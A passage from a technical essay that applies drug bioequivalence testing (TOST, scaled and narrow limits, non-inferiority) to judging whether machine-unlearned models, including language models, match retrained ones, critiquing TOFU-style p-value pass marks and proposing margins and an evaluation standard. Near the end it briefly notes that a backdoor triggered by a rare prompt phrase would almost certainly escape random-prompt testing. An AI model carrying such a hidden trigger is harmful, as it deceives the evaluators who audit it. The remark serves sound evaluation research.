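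Regulators don't need to correct for running multiple tests when the copy must pass on every endpoint. A correction is usually needed because each test adds another chance of a false positive. Here, a wrong approval happens only if the copy is outside the limits on at least one endpoint and still passes on all of them. The chance of passing on an endpoint where it is outside the limits is at most 5%, so the chance of passing on all of them is also at most 5%, however many endpoints there are and however they are related.

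The argument fails if only one formulation has to pass. Suppose a manufacturer tests three, all just outside the limits. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one would wrongly pass is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. M13A therefore requires no adjustment when all the formulations have to pass, but states that an adjustment may be needed when only one has to.

Requiring a drug to pass every test makes it more likely that a good copy will be rejected. A pill with three ingredients must pass six tests, one for Cmax and one for AUC for each ingredient. If a good copy had a 95% chance of passing each test and the results were independent, it would pass all six only 74% of the time. The true figure would be higher, because Cmax and AUC come from the same blood samples and tend to rise and fall together.

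### Average, population and individual bioequivalence

Everything so far concerns *average bioequivalence*, which compares the two products' means. Two products can have the same mean and still differ in ways that matter to patients. One might be much less consistent from dose to dose. Or a copy might give half of all patients 25% more of the drug than the original does and the other half 20% less, and the ratio between the products, averaged on the log scale, would still be exactly 1.

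*Population bioequivalence* adds a comparison of how much the results vary. With means μ and variances σ² on the log scale, T for the test product and R for the reference, the criterion is

θ = [(μ_T − μ_R)² + σ_T² − σ_R²] / σ_R².

If σ_R is below 0.1, the FDA divides by 0.01 instead, so that a very consistent original doesn't make the standard impossible to meet. The test compares the gap between a copy and an original with the gap between two samples of the original. The ratio of their typical sizes is √(θ/2 + 1), which is 1 if the copy behaves like another sample of the original. The FDA draft sets the limit for θ at 2.089, which allows the typical gap between copy and original to be up to 1.43 times the typical gap between two samples of the original.

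If σ_R is 0.1 and the means are equal, the copy's standard deviation can be as high as 0.176, which is 76% higher than the original's. A copy that varies less than the original is allowed a larger difference in means, because its variance term is negative. The FDA uses this criterion mainly for certain laboratory tests, such as those on nasal sprays.

*Individual bioequivalence* tests whether a person who switches from one product to the other would notice a change. It adds the variance, across people, of each person's difference between the two products. In the earlier example, where the copy errs in one direction for half of all patients and in the other direction for the rest, that variance is large although the average difference is zero. Estimating it properly requires giving people both products more than once. The FDA introduced the population and individual approaches together in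 2001, but no longer uses the individual one for regulatory decisions. Average bioequivalence remains the standard for generics.

### Wider and narrower limits

For drugs with high within-person variation, the ordinary rule demands very large trials. The usual justification for relaxing it is that patients on the original already experience large swings from one dose to the next, so a smaller difference between products is unlikely to harm them. The FDA counts a drug as highly variable if its within-person variation is at least 30%, and then allows *scaled* limits, which widen with the original's variation. The applicant has to show that

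(μ_T − μ_R)² / σ_WR² < (ln 1.25)² / 0.25² ≈ 0.80,

where σ_WR is the within-person standard deviation of the original. At 40% variation this corresponds to limits of about 71% to 141%. The interval from the failed trial, 0.78 to 1.15, lies comfortably inside them. That trial couldn't have used them, however, because the applicant has to give each volunteer the original at least twice to measure its variation. The observed ratio must also be between 80% and 125%, so a wide limit can't excuse a large difference.

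Scaling weakens the principle that noise counts against the applicant. A carelessly run trial could make the original drug look more variable than it is, which would give the applicant wider limits. To address this, the FDA tells applicants in its draft to ensure that extreme values don't inflate the estimate of variability.

European regulators are stricter. They widen the limits for Cmax but not for AUC. *On the leveling-off properties of the new bioequivalence limits* (2011) describes how the EMA's limits stop widening at 69.84% to 143.19%, when within-person variation reaches 50%. The EMA also uses a second constraint to keep out products that differ too much.

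Some drugs need narrower limits because a small change in dose can be dangerous. With the blood thinner warfarin, slightly too little can allow a clot and slightly too much can cause bleeding. For these *narrow therapeutic index* drugs, the FDA again scales the limits to the original's variation, but starts from much tighter limits. If the original has 10% within-person variation, the limits are about 90% to 111%. The copy must also pass the ordinary 80% to 125% test, and the data must rule out a within-person standard deviation more than 2.5 times the original's. European regulators use fixed limits of 90.00% to 111.11%. The ICH is working on a common guideline, M13C, for highly variable and narrow-index drugs, and the FDA expects a draft for consultation in June 2027.

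### Non-inferiority trials

Sometimes a difference matters in only one direction. Manufacturers make some opioid tablets hard to crush or dissolve so that people can't easily snort or inject them. A generic version has to be *no less* resistant to abuse than the original, but it can be more resistant. The FDA recommends a *non-inferiority test* here, which is one half of TOST.

Researchers use the same test for new treatments when giving patients a placebo would be unethical because an effective drug exists. They compare the new drug with the old one and try to show that it isn't worse by more than a margin. The margin must be smaller than the old drug's whole benefit, or a useless drug could pass.

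Suppose earlier trials found that an antibiotic cures 20 percentage points more patients than a placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 28 points. A cautious researcher takes 12 points as the known effect. A margin of 12 points would allow the new drug to lose all of that effect, so regulators usually require it to preserve a fraction, often half, which gives a margin of 6 points. The new drug passes if its cure rate is 2 points lower than the old one's, with an interval from 5 points lower to 1 point higher. It would fail if the interval extended to 7 points lower.

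This reasoning assumes that the old drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the earlier ones, which can't be checked without a placebo group. An antibiotic, for example, may have become less effective because bacteria are now resistant to it. A poorly run trial can also help the applicant. Random noise widens the interval, which makes passing harder, but if patients in both groups forget to take their tablets, the groups become more alike, and a bad drug may pass. When generics have to be compared by their effects on patients, as with some skin creams, the FDA therefore recommends including a placebo group. Both products must beat the placebo, which shows that the trial could have detected a difference.

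Changing the comparator is a further danger. If each new antibiotic is 4 points worse than the one before and becomes the standard for the next, the whole 12 points are lost in three generations. Generics avoid this drift because every applicant must compare its drug with the reference product the FDA chooses, usually the original.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics object that a single range for most drugs is arbitrary. A 15% change in exposure is harmless for some medicines but not for others, and 80% isn't a biological threshold. The narrower limits for dangerous drugs partly answer this objection. The regulator also sets the range before the trial, so applicants can't choose a margin to fit their results. This makes a conventional margin fairer than one the applicant chooses for each drug, though 20% may still be wrong for a particular drug.

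Two generics can also differ more from each other than either does from the original. One with a ratio of 0.90 and another with a ratio of 1.10 could both pass the 24-person trial with 20% variation, although the second delivers 22% more of the drug than the first. A pharmacist may switch a patient between them even if nobody has compared the two. This is probably acceptable for most drugs, but it is a good reason for the tighter rules on drugs like warfarin.

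The other main complaint is that trials have low power, so good copies fail too often. With 24 people and 40% variation, a copy *identical* to the original would pass only about a quarter of the time. With 20% variation, it would pass more than 95% of the time. Applicants can plan for this, and the FDA draft recommends enough volunteers for at least an 80% chance of passing. If the true ratio is 0.95, that takes about 20 people at 20% variation and about 66 at 40%. Repeated dosing and scaled limits reduce the number needed, and a manufacturer may plan an interim analysis at which it can add volunteers, provided that the method keeps the risk of a wrong approval at 5%. Even so, at 80% power, one acceptable copy in five fails its trial. Regulators accept this because a manufacturer whose copy fails can try again, while a wrong approval could harm patients.

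Repeating a trial makes a copy more likely to pass by chance. A copy at the edge of the limits has a 5% chance of passing each trial, so it has about an even chance of passing at least one of 14. The FDA therefore requires applicants to submit every bioequivalence study of the same formulation, including the failures.

An equivalence test also covers only the product that the volunteers took. In 2007, patients complained that Budeprion XL 300 mg, a generic antidepressant, worked less well than the original, Wellbutrin XL. The FDA at first defended the generic. It had approved the 300 mg tablet based on a trial of the 150 mg one, partly because of concern about seizures at the higher dose. When the FDA later had the 300 mg tablet tested in volunteers, the tablet failed, and in 2012 the agency announced that it was not therapeutically equivalent to the original.

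## Testing that two models are close enough

Most tests of unlearning, unlike bioequivalence tests, assume that the unlearned model matches the retrained one unless the data show a difference, so a method can pass just because there is too little data.

### A high p-value as a pass mark

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) counts a high p-value from its test of truth ratios as good forgetting, and later papers do the same. *TULIP* (2026) says a higher p-value means the unlearned model "behaves more similarly" to the retrained one.

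A p-value depends on the sample size as well as on the difference. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximation for TOFU's test:

p ≈ 2 · exp(−n · D²),

where n is the number of forgotten questions and D is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 60% of one model's truth ratios are below 0.8 but only 45% of the other's are, D is at least 0.15, or 15 points. TOFU has 20 questions about each author and forget sets of 2, 10 or 20 authors.

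| Forgotten authors | Questions | p-value for a gap of 15 points | Largest gap with p above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | about 0.8 | 30 points |
| 10 | 200 | 0.02 | 14 points |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0002 | 10 points |

The same gap passes comfortably when the test covers two authors and clearly fails when it covers twenty, so an evaluator can make any method look better by asking fewer questions. The test also treats the two sets of ratios as independent, although both come from the same questions. A question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, which pulls the two distributions together and makes passing even easier.

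Results in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) fit this pattern. With a 1-billion-parameter model, its method had a p-value of 0.77 on the two-author forget set. On the ten-author set the p-value fell below 0.05, and the paper notes that the larger sample gives the test more power. A gap of about 15 points would give a p-value of 0.77 on 40 questions and about 0.02 on 200, so the sample size alone could explain the change. With a larger model, a competing method passed with a p-value of 0.58 only because unlearning had wrecked the model.

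Papers also disagree about the p-value needed to pass TOFU's test. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) and the activation-redirection paper use 0.05, while Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, use 0.1, and all of them attribute their figure to TOFU. The choice affects which methods pass. Lizzo and Heck compared seven methods on the 20-author set, and only their own, UNLEARN, passed on all three language models they tried. Another method, FLAT, had p-values between 0.069 and 0.084, so it would have passed on all three at 0.05. On Llama 3, the p-values correspond to gaps of about 7 points for UNLEARN and 9 for FLAT.

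*DP2Unlearning* mentions that some applications prefer a threshold of 0.01. In an ordinary study, that threshold would require stronger evidence to claim a discovery, but here it would let worse models pass because a method succeeds by staying above it.

Researchers in other fields make the same mistake. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of "null results"*, describe projects that called a replication successful when both the original experiment and the repeat found no significant effect. They point out that small enough samples can almost guarantee such a success, and recommend equivalence tests as one remedy. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, raise a similar objection to audits that treat failed membership inference as proof of forgetting.

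### Correctly retrained models that fail

With enough models, however, a test of exact equality will find a difference between almost any two training recipes, because they rarely produce exactly the same distribution of models. Ribero and colleagues demonstrated this with a small image network trained on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs, in batches of 128 images. The forget set was ten random images. They made 5,000 models with each method and split them into ten groups of 500 so they could run every test ten times.

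Four of the methods were unlearning methods, which changed only the network's last two layers: finetuning on the retain set, pruning the neurons that respond most to the forget set, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), and training on random labels. The other two trained new networks from scratch on the retain set, but one stopped after five epochs and the other used batches of 256. Both are valid ways of retraining because neither network was trained on the forgotten images.

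Each two-sample test measures the distance between the group of models under test and a group retrained with the standard recipe. It then pools the models, randomly reassigns them to two groups many times, and recalculates the distance each time. If the original distance is larger than about 95% of the recalculated ones, the test reports a difference. Ribero and colleagues used several distances, including the hockey-stick divergence, *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) and KALE, a relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The table shows how many times out of ten each test reported a difference.

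| Group under test | Exact equality, MMD or hockey-stick | Exact equality, KALE | Hockey-stick, ε = 0.1 | Relative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Pruning | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| SSD | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Random labels | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained, half the epochs | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Retrained, larger batches | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

With MMD or the hockey-stick divergence, the test of exact equality rejected everything, including both kinds of valid retraining. Even with a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the networks with half the training failed every time and those with larger batches failed four times, whereas pruning and SSD failed only once each. Random shuffling guarantees a 5% false-alarm rate only when the two distributions are identical, so some of the rejections at ε = 0.1 may be false alarms.

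The KALE column shows that a method can pass because the test is weak. KALE detected no difference for pruning, SSD or random labels in any of the ten runs, although the other distances always detected one. An evaluator who ran only KALE and counted a failure to reject as success would have approved all three methods.

Ribero and colleagues consider testing whether the unlearned models match those produced by at least one valid retraining recipe, but say that a practical way to do this remains an open problem. Such a test would also still start from the assumption that unlearning succeeded.

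### Closer to the retrained model than to the original

Their solution is a *relative test*, which adds the original models as a third group and uses MMD to measure distance. A formula called a kernel gives any two models a similarity, which is 1 if their outputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Then

MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

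The relative test calculates

MMD²(unlearned, retrained) − MMD²(unlearned, original)

and divides it by its standard error. A result above 1.645 is significant evidence that the unlearned models are closer to the original ones. In the experiment, the test rejected finetuning, pruning and SSD every time, and never rejected random labels or either kind of retraining. In Google's announcement of the work, Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, cautions that the experiment used simplified versions of the unlearning methods and can't rank the published ones.

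The relative test tolerates ordinary differences between training recipes and doesn't require anyone to choose a margin. However, it still counts a lack of evidence as a pass, so any method would pass with a small enough sample. Ribero writes that auditors can now "statistically prove whether a model is behaving unsafely", but they can prove only that it is, because a pass could simply mean the sample was too small. An auditor could fix this by reversing the null hypothesis and requiring significant evidence that the unlearned models are closer to the retrained ones.

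Even then the test would be easy to pass. Suppose that forget accuracy is 98% for the original model and 86% for the retrained one. A model with 91.9% is closer to the retrained model, but it has kept almost half of the excess accuracy. The test also sets no limit on over-forgetting. Even a model with 0% passes, because it is 86 points from the retrained model and 98 from the original. On forget accuracy alone, the relative test is equivalent to a removal score that passes any model below 92%.

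Comparing full outputs with MMD doesn't reliably catch over-forgetting either. If unlearning damages a model so badly that its outputs resemble neither those of the retrained models nor those of the original ones, both between-group similarities are close to zero. The formula then reduces to the average similarity among the retrained models minus the average similarity among the original ones, so whether the damaged model passes depends only on which reference group varies less.

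How strict the test is also depends on the forget set. Removing ten images out of about 45,000 hardly changes a network, so half the distance between the original and retrained models is tiny. For a large forget set, a remaining gap of half that distance could be serious. The relative test is most useful when the original and retrained models clearly differ, because it can then screen out methods that have barely changed the original.

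### An auditor that can only refute

Triantafillou and colleagues converted an attack's error rates into an estimate of ε. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, calculate a lower bound on ε that holds with 95% confidence, for δ = 0. Their auditor plays a guessing game:

1. Divide a pool of candidate data into m batches and choose half of them at random.
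2. Train a model on the retain set and the chosen batches, then use the unlearning method to remove those batches.
3. From the unlearned model's outputs, guess which batches it trained on and which it never saw, with the option of skipping doubtful ones.
4. Repeat with new random choices and average the number of correct guesses.

If the method satisfies the definition for some ε, each unlearned model's distribution is within ε of the same retrained one. Two unlearned models from different choices of batches are therefore within 2ε of each other, which limits how well anyone can guess. With six batches, there are 20 ways to choose three. The auditor can name the right three with a probability of at most

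e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19).

An auditor can succeed at most 5% of the time if ε = 0 and 28% of the time if ε = 1. An auditor who succeeds significantly more than 28% of the time has refuted the claim that ε is 1 or less.

On CIFAR-100, with a random pool of 4,500 images, the lower bound was 79.5 for gradient ascent followed by finetuning and 81.5 for finetuning alone. It was highest, at 142.5, for a Newton-style method that adds noise. That method has a certificate, but the proof assumes a convex error function, which a neural network doesn't have.

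A bound of 80 on ε allows a probability ratio of e^80, but that ratio covers the whole forget set at once, so thousands of small leaks add up to it. Each image was its own batch, and the auditor made 3,000 guesses per run. By the paper's formula, the auditor needs to get only about two-thirds of those guesses right to reach a bound of about 80. This refutes any claim of a small ε for the whole request, but it implies a much more modest risk for a typical image, which an attacker could not identify with near certainty.

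Low bounds are harder to interpret. For model clipping, a certified method, the bound was about zero at every setting, even when the certificate guaranteed only that ε was at most 100,000. Either the method is far better than its certificate, or the attack is too weak to detect the difference. On a simple convex problem, where Sarmasarkar and colleagues expected a tighter audit, two versions of the audit gave bounds of only 2.5 and 1.2 for a method certified at ε = 10.

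Too few runs can also produce a lower bound of zero. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried an older auditor that only distinguishes two unlearned models with different forget sets. With ten runs, its bound was zero even if it never made a mistake, because ten correct guesses could be luck. An audit like this can refute a claimed ε, but confirming the claim requires an upper bound, which certified methods get from a mathematical proof.

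### Three methods and one margin

An equivalence test, by contrast, can support a claim of closeness. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator produces ten original models and ten retrained models, each with its own seed, and applies three unlearning methods to all ten originals. Before seeing any results, the evaluator decides that a difference of less than 3 percentage points in average forget accuracy doesn't matter. Under TOST, a method passes if the 90% confidence interval for its difference from retraining lies entirely between −3 and +3 percentage points.

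The retrained models average 86%, with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Method | Average (standard deviation) | Ordinary significance test | 90% interval for the difference | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% (1) | significant, p = 0.0003 | 1.2 to 2.8 | passes |
| B | 70% (1) | significant, p < 0.0001 | −16.8 to −15.2 | fails |
| C | 85.5% (6) | not significant, p = 0.8 | −4.0 to 3.0 | fails |

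For method A, the standard error of the difference is √(1²/10 + 1²/10) ≈ 0.45. Multiplying by the t-value of 1.73 gives an interval of 2 ± 0.8. For method C, the standard error is √(1²/10 + 6²/10) ≈ 1.92. The t-value is slightly higher, at 1.82, because the two groups have such different spreads. The interval is −0.5 ± 3.5.

Each way of scoring favours a different method. B ranks first on a removal score because it has the lowest forget accuracy. An evaluator who treats a non-significant difference as success would approve only C, whose results vary so much that ten seeds are too few to detect a difference. Only A passes the equivalence test. A's 2-point difference from retraining is real, but the evaluator had decided beforehand that a difference of this size was acceptable.

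B fails because it over-forgets by about 16 points, and more seeds would only confirm that. C fails because ten seeds are too few to show that it is close to retraining on average, though it might be. It would barely pass with 18 seeds per group if the averages and standard deviations stayed the same. A passed but might not pass again. If its true difference is exactly 2 points, it would pass about 70% of the time with ten new seeds per group.

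C would be a poor method even if it were run with enough seeds to pass. If its results follow a bell curve, about 62% of its models are more than 3 points from the retrained average, and a developer releases only one of them. Average bioequivalence has the same weakness, because it compares averages and not the spread of individual results.

A also has a weakness. Its average is within the margin, but its models are still fairly easy to distinguish from retrained ones. Suppose unlearned and retrained models are equally common, and an attacker calls a model unlearned if its forget accuracy is above 87%. The attacker is right about 84% of the time. An evaluator has to compare whole distributions to detect problems like these.

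### Equivalence of whole distributions

Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, reverse the null hypothesis for whole distributions. They presume that the MMD between two distributions is at least a margin θ, and look for evidence that it is smaller. Their more reliable test uses the triangle inequality. The true distance can't be larger than the observed distance between the two samples plus the distance from each sample to the distribution it came from:

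true distance ≤ observed distance + sampling error of group 1 + sampling error of group 2.

The test repeatedly resamples the data to estimate η, a value that the two sampling errors together exceed only 5% of the time. The distributions count as equivalent if the observed distance plus η is less than the margin θ. For example, if the observed distance is 0.10 and η is 0.15, the distributions would pass at a margin of 0.30 but fail at 0.20.

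Liu and Gandy also tested a version that uses a normal approximation instead of resampling. It has more power, but the approximation becomes inaccurate when the margin is small. In one experiment, they compared images of the handwritten digit 1 with a mixture of 1s and 3s. The normal version too often found the two equivalent when the true distance was at or above the margin, while the resampling version controlled its error rate.

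The resampling version needs many models. If two models from the same group have an average similarity of 0.5, two groups with nothing in common have an MMD of 1. With ten models per group, the observed distance between two groups from the same distribution is typically about 0.3, and the sampling errors add up to about 0.45. Even perfect unlearning would therefore usually fail at any margin below roughly 0.8, which is close to the MMD of two groups with nothing in common. With 500 models per group, as in the experiment by Ribero and colleagues, perfect unlearning could pass at a margin a little above 0.1. Training that many models is practical for small image networks but not for large language models.

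As one option, Liu and Gandy suggest setting θ to the smallest margin that gives the test a desired power, such as 80%. For unlearning, this would bring back the problem with TOFU, because the margin widens as the number of models falls. With ten models per group, the margin would be so wide that even a bad method could pass. To prevent this, the evaluator has to set the margin according to which differences matter, and then train enough models to test it.

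### Closeness on every possible input

Without further assumptions, no test can show the stronger claim that the unlearned model is within the margin of the retrained one on *every* possible input. Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data*, prove this for studies of treatment effects, in which researchers want to show that an estimate is accurate to within stated limits for every kind of patient. If an equivalence test approves bad estimates at most 5% of the time, it also approves good ones at most 5% of the time, so it does no better than approving one estimate in twenty at random.

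The proof starts from an estimate whose error is within the limits for everyone. It then adds a narrow spike that pushes the error past the limits for a tiny group of patients. As the spike gets narrower, the chance that the data include any of these patients approaches zero, and the two cases become impossible to distinguish. The test may approve the estimate with the spike at most 5% of the time, so it can't approve the original more often than that.

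The theorem isn't about unlearning, but the spike has a counterpart in a model that behaves like the retrained one except when a prompt contains a certain phrase. If one prompt in a million contains it, an evaluator who tries 10,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of missing it. Less contrived gaps occur in practice. Lizzo and Heck used English questions to make a language model unlearn TOFU's invented authors. The model then met their TOFU criterion in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but not in Hindi written in Devanagari.

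Fawkes and colleagues show that closeness can still be disproved, and in unlearning a few inputs with a large, repeatable difference can be enough. An evaluator can also test a more limited claim, such as closeness on a fixed list of questions, by testing each one. Average accuracy over randomly drawn inputs is testable too, because a very rare input can hardly change it. Princeton Language and Intelligence likewise define retrain equivalence by the *average* distance between two models' predictions. Average loss is harder to test, because loss has no upper limit and a few rare inputs can dominate it.

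Another option is to assume that the difference between the two models changes smoothly across inputs, which rules out narrow spikes. Fawkes and colleagues make this assumption for treatment effects. It is hard to defend for a neural network that may contain a backdoor, since a backdoor is such a spike.

### Equivalence tests in unlearning research

A few papers on unlearning use TOST, but for other comparisons. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) compared standard SalUn, which updates only the weights most relevant to the forget set, with a version that updates an equal number of random weights and one that updates all weights. They measured how well they could recover the forgotten class from the network's features, and set an equivalence margin of 5 points based on the variation between seeds.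 On CIFAR-10, the three versions were equivalent to each other, but all were about 52 points above the retrained model. Habbati and colleagues also remark that TOST appears to be unused for equivalence claims in unlearning.

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a study of copyright, uses TOST to compare NPO-unlearned models with the original instruction-tuned models on retained texts. The margin was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no measure passed. The paper concludes that equivalence "is therefore rejected", but failing an equivalence test doesn't prove that two models differ. This is the reverse of TOFU's mistake. On one measure of Dutch narrative voice, the averages were 1.0 and 0.979, well within the margin, so the test may have failed because the data were too few or too noisy.

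*Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares unlearning with retraining, applying eight procedures to the same 200 deletion requests. It warns that overlapping confidence intervals don't establish equivalence, but it doesn't use an equivalence margin in its own comparison.

No published study seems to have tested unlearned models against a family of retrained ones with the null hypothesis reversed and the margin fixed in advance. For unlearning, the procedure in the three-method example is therefore still a proposal, and nobody knows how many existing methods would pass the test.

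## Setting the margin and writing an evaluation standard

In the three-method example, method A passed because the evaluator accepted differences of up to 3 percentage points in average forget accuracy. It would have failed with a margin of 2 points. An evaluator can base the margin on the spread among retrained models, on a fraction of the gap between the original and retrained models, on the harm an attacker could do, or on convention.

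### The spread among retrained models

Retraining a model with a new seed changes it, and someone who asked for deletion can hardly object if unlearning leaves a difference no larger than that. An evaluator can therefore set the margin from the standard deviation across retrained models, much as regulators scale the limits for highly variable drugs. Habbati and colleagues set their 5-point margin this way. Their measure varied by about 3 to 4 points between seeds, and they argued that nobody could distinguish a difference inside the margin from noise. That holds for a single pair of runs, but averaging over many seeds can reveal much smaller differences.

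The retrained models in the three-method example have a standard deviation of 1 point. The evaluator must choose how many standard deviations to allow: Method A fails with a margin of one and passes with a margin of three. The estimate of 1 point is rough because it comes from only ten models, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8. The estimate should come from a separate batch of retrained models, so that the margin doesn't depend on the results being tested.

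The main weakness of basing the margin on noise is that noise has no fixed relation to harm. A margin as wide as the noise in Yang and Yeung's least stable model family would let an unlearned model assign a forgotten answer 18 times the probability that a retrained model does. A developer could also widen the margin by choosing an unstable training recipe.

### A fraction of the gap between original and retrained

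Unlearning is supposed to close the gap between the original and retrained models, so an evaluator can require a method to close a stated share of it. This resembles the rule that a new antibiotic must preserve part of the old one's benefit. Suppose the original models in the example average 98% on the forget set. The retrained models average 86%, so the gap is 12 points, and a method required to remove 90% of it may leave at most 1.2 points. Method A averages 88%, which means it has removed 10 of the 12 points, or 83%. It now fails, because the confidence interval for its remaining gap, from 1.22 to 2.78 points, lies entirely above the margin. The earlier margin of 3 points is equivalent to requiring a method to remove 75% of the gap.

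A method that does nothing can't pass under this rule, but it might pass under a margin based on noise, which could be wider than the whole gap. However, the rule becomes impractical when the gap is small. With a gap of 2 points, the margin would be 0.2 points, and even a perfect method would need about 430 models of each kind for an 80% chance of passing.

Small gaps are common when the retain set contains close relatives of the deleted record. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* measured this on artificial data. With one relative in the retain set, the retrained model's typical error on the deleted record was about an eighth of its error with none.

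A large gap causes the opposite problem. When Gao and colleagues removed a whole class from CIFAR-10, retraining reduced accuracy on that class from 94% to 0%. A model that closed 90% of this gap would still have 9.4% accuracy on the class. The rule also doesn't justify any particular limit on over-forgetting.

### The harm an attacker could do

A third approach is to set the margin by how much an outsider may learn. Suppose evaluators decide that an attacker guessing whether a model has been through unlearning may be right at most 55% of the time. Under (ε, δ)-unlearning with δ = 0, ε can then be at most ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. The attacker's conclusion also depends on their prior suspicion. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the model has been through unlearning can raise that estimate to at most 6% at ε = 0.2, but to as much as 12.5% at ε = 1.

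A theorem in the materials paper turns ε into limits on an average error. If retrained models have an average error of Φ on the forget set, then with δ = 0 the unlearned models must satisfy

e^(−ε) · Φ ≤ average error of unlearned models ≤ e^ε · Φ.

The theorem applies the same limits to the share of correct answers, but in this example they are looser. The retrained models get 14% of the forget set wrong. At ε = 0.2, unlearned models must get between 11.5% and 17.1% wrong, so their accuracy can be up to 2.5 points higher than the retrained models' or up to 3.1 points lower. Method B over-forgets and gets 30% wrong, so by the same formula its ε must be at least ln(0.30/0.14) ≈ 0.76.

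A method must stay inside these limits to have a small ε, but doing so doesn't prove that ε is small. Method A's average of 88% is inside them, yet an attacker can tell its models from retrained ones about 84% of the time. To support a claim about ε, an evaluator has to compare whole distributions or rely on a mathematical proof. This makes the approach the most demanding of the four, although it connects most clearly to what might happen to a person.

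### Convention

Drug regulators use the same margin, 80% to 125%, for most products without deriving it from each drug's effects. Unlearning research has few comparable conventions, but one is the MUSE benchmark's accepted range of −5% to 5% for its privacy score. A fixed range makes results comparable and stops developers from choosing a margin that suits them.

A three-point drop in accuracy is minor if it is from 53% to 50%, but it quadruples the number of errors if it is from 99% to 96%. A convention for accuracy would probably work better if it limited the ratio of the odds, p/(1 − p), rather than the difference in percentage points.

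The table applies several margins to methods A and C. Method B fails under all of them.

| Basis of the margin | Allowed difference in points | Method A | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation of retrained models | −1 to +1 | fails | fails |
| Three standard deviations | −3 to +3 | passes | fails |
| At least 90% of the gap removed | −1.2 to +1.2 | fails | fails |
| Attacker right at most 55% of the time | −3.1 to +2.5 | fails | fails |
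| A convention of 5 points | −5 to +5 | passes | passes |

For personal data, the margin should depend first on the harm an error could do to the person. The fraction of the gap is a sensible additional requirement when the gap is large enough to measure. The spread among retrained models is more useful for choosing the number of seeds than for deciding what is acceptable. Until there is better evidence about harm, a conventional margin set by a regulator would be safer than letting each developer choose its own.

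### Different limits for forgetting too little and too much

TOST works just as well with unequal limits, because it tests each limit separately. For a patient's record, an error in either direction can expose the patient, so the limits should be about equally strict. For novels whose removal is public knowledge, an evaluator might allow forget accuracy to be up to 6 points below the retrained model's but only 2 points above it, if the model still performs well on other books. For dangerous abilities, there may be no reason to limit over-forgetting.

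Each measure needs its own limits. Higher accuracy on the forget set suggests under-forgetting, but higher loss suggests over-forgetting, so if the upper limit is the stricter one for accuracy, the lower limit should be the stricter one for loss.

### Averages and individual people

An average can stay within its margin even if unlearning works badly for a few people. Suppose a request covers 1,000 photographs and a method matches retraining on 950 of them. On the other 50, retrained models are correct 40% of the time and unlearned models are always correct. Average accuracy across all 1,000 is then only 3 points higher than after retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore estimated ε separately for each photograph.

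European regulators also look at individuals. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, says in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average across people isn't enough.

Requiring every photograph to pass its own equivalence test would be too strict. If a perfect method had a 99% chance of passing each test and the results were independent, it would pass all 1,000 tests less than once in 20,000 attempts. A more practical rule limits the share of examples that fall outside an individual margin. If an evaluator checks 299 randomly chosen deletions and finds none outside the margin, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such deletions fall outside it. This assumes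 the evaluator has enough models to judge each deletion reliably. The examples that networks memorise most strongly need a separate check, because a random sample may contain very few of them.

### Margins chosen after seeing the data

Method A's interval ends at 2.78 points. A developer who saw this before setting the margin could choose 2.8 and declare the models equivalent. Any method could pass that way, since some margin is always wide enough. The 5% limit on wrong approvals applies only if the margin doesn't depend on the results.

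Zhang and Yang (2026) apply this caveat to their own tests in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, which studies what happens when a language model that grades research proposals is replaced by a newer version. In one test, they gave both versions the same facts and found no clear change in the gap between their scores. TOST ruled out a change of 0.143 standard deviations or more, but that figure came from the data, so they call it an exclusion bound and don't claim equivalence. A reader who had already decided that a change of 0.2 standard deviations wouldn't matter can still use the bound to conclude that the change is small enough.

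Before each of six stages in their study, Zhang and Yang also recorded cryptographic hashes of their settings, prompts and analysis code, so that anyone can detect later changes. They logged 17 amendments and listed failed tests along with successful ones. An unlearning evaluator could record the margin in the same way before testing begins.

### A standard for removing data

The following steps combine these choices with the drug regulators' method. They apply to removing particular records, and the numbers in them would depend on the case.

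1. State the purpose. Say whose data the developer is removing, what could harm them, and whether an attacker might have the weights or a copy of the original model.

2. Define the reference family. Retrain with the original recipe and the original order of training stages, leaving out only the forget set and varying the seed. Check for duplicates of forgotten records in the retain set, and check that the original model differs measurably from the retrained ones.

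3. Choose the measures. Include one for accuracy, one for confidence on individual examples and one for membership inference. If outsiders will have the weights, add a measure of the internal features. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) suggests testing with functions that an adversary might actually use to tell unlearned models from retrained ones, which is easier than comparing all the weights.

4. Fix the margins. Set an upper and a lower limit for each measure, a limit on the share of badly treated examples, and a date by which all of these are public.

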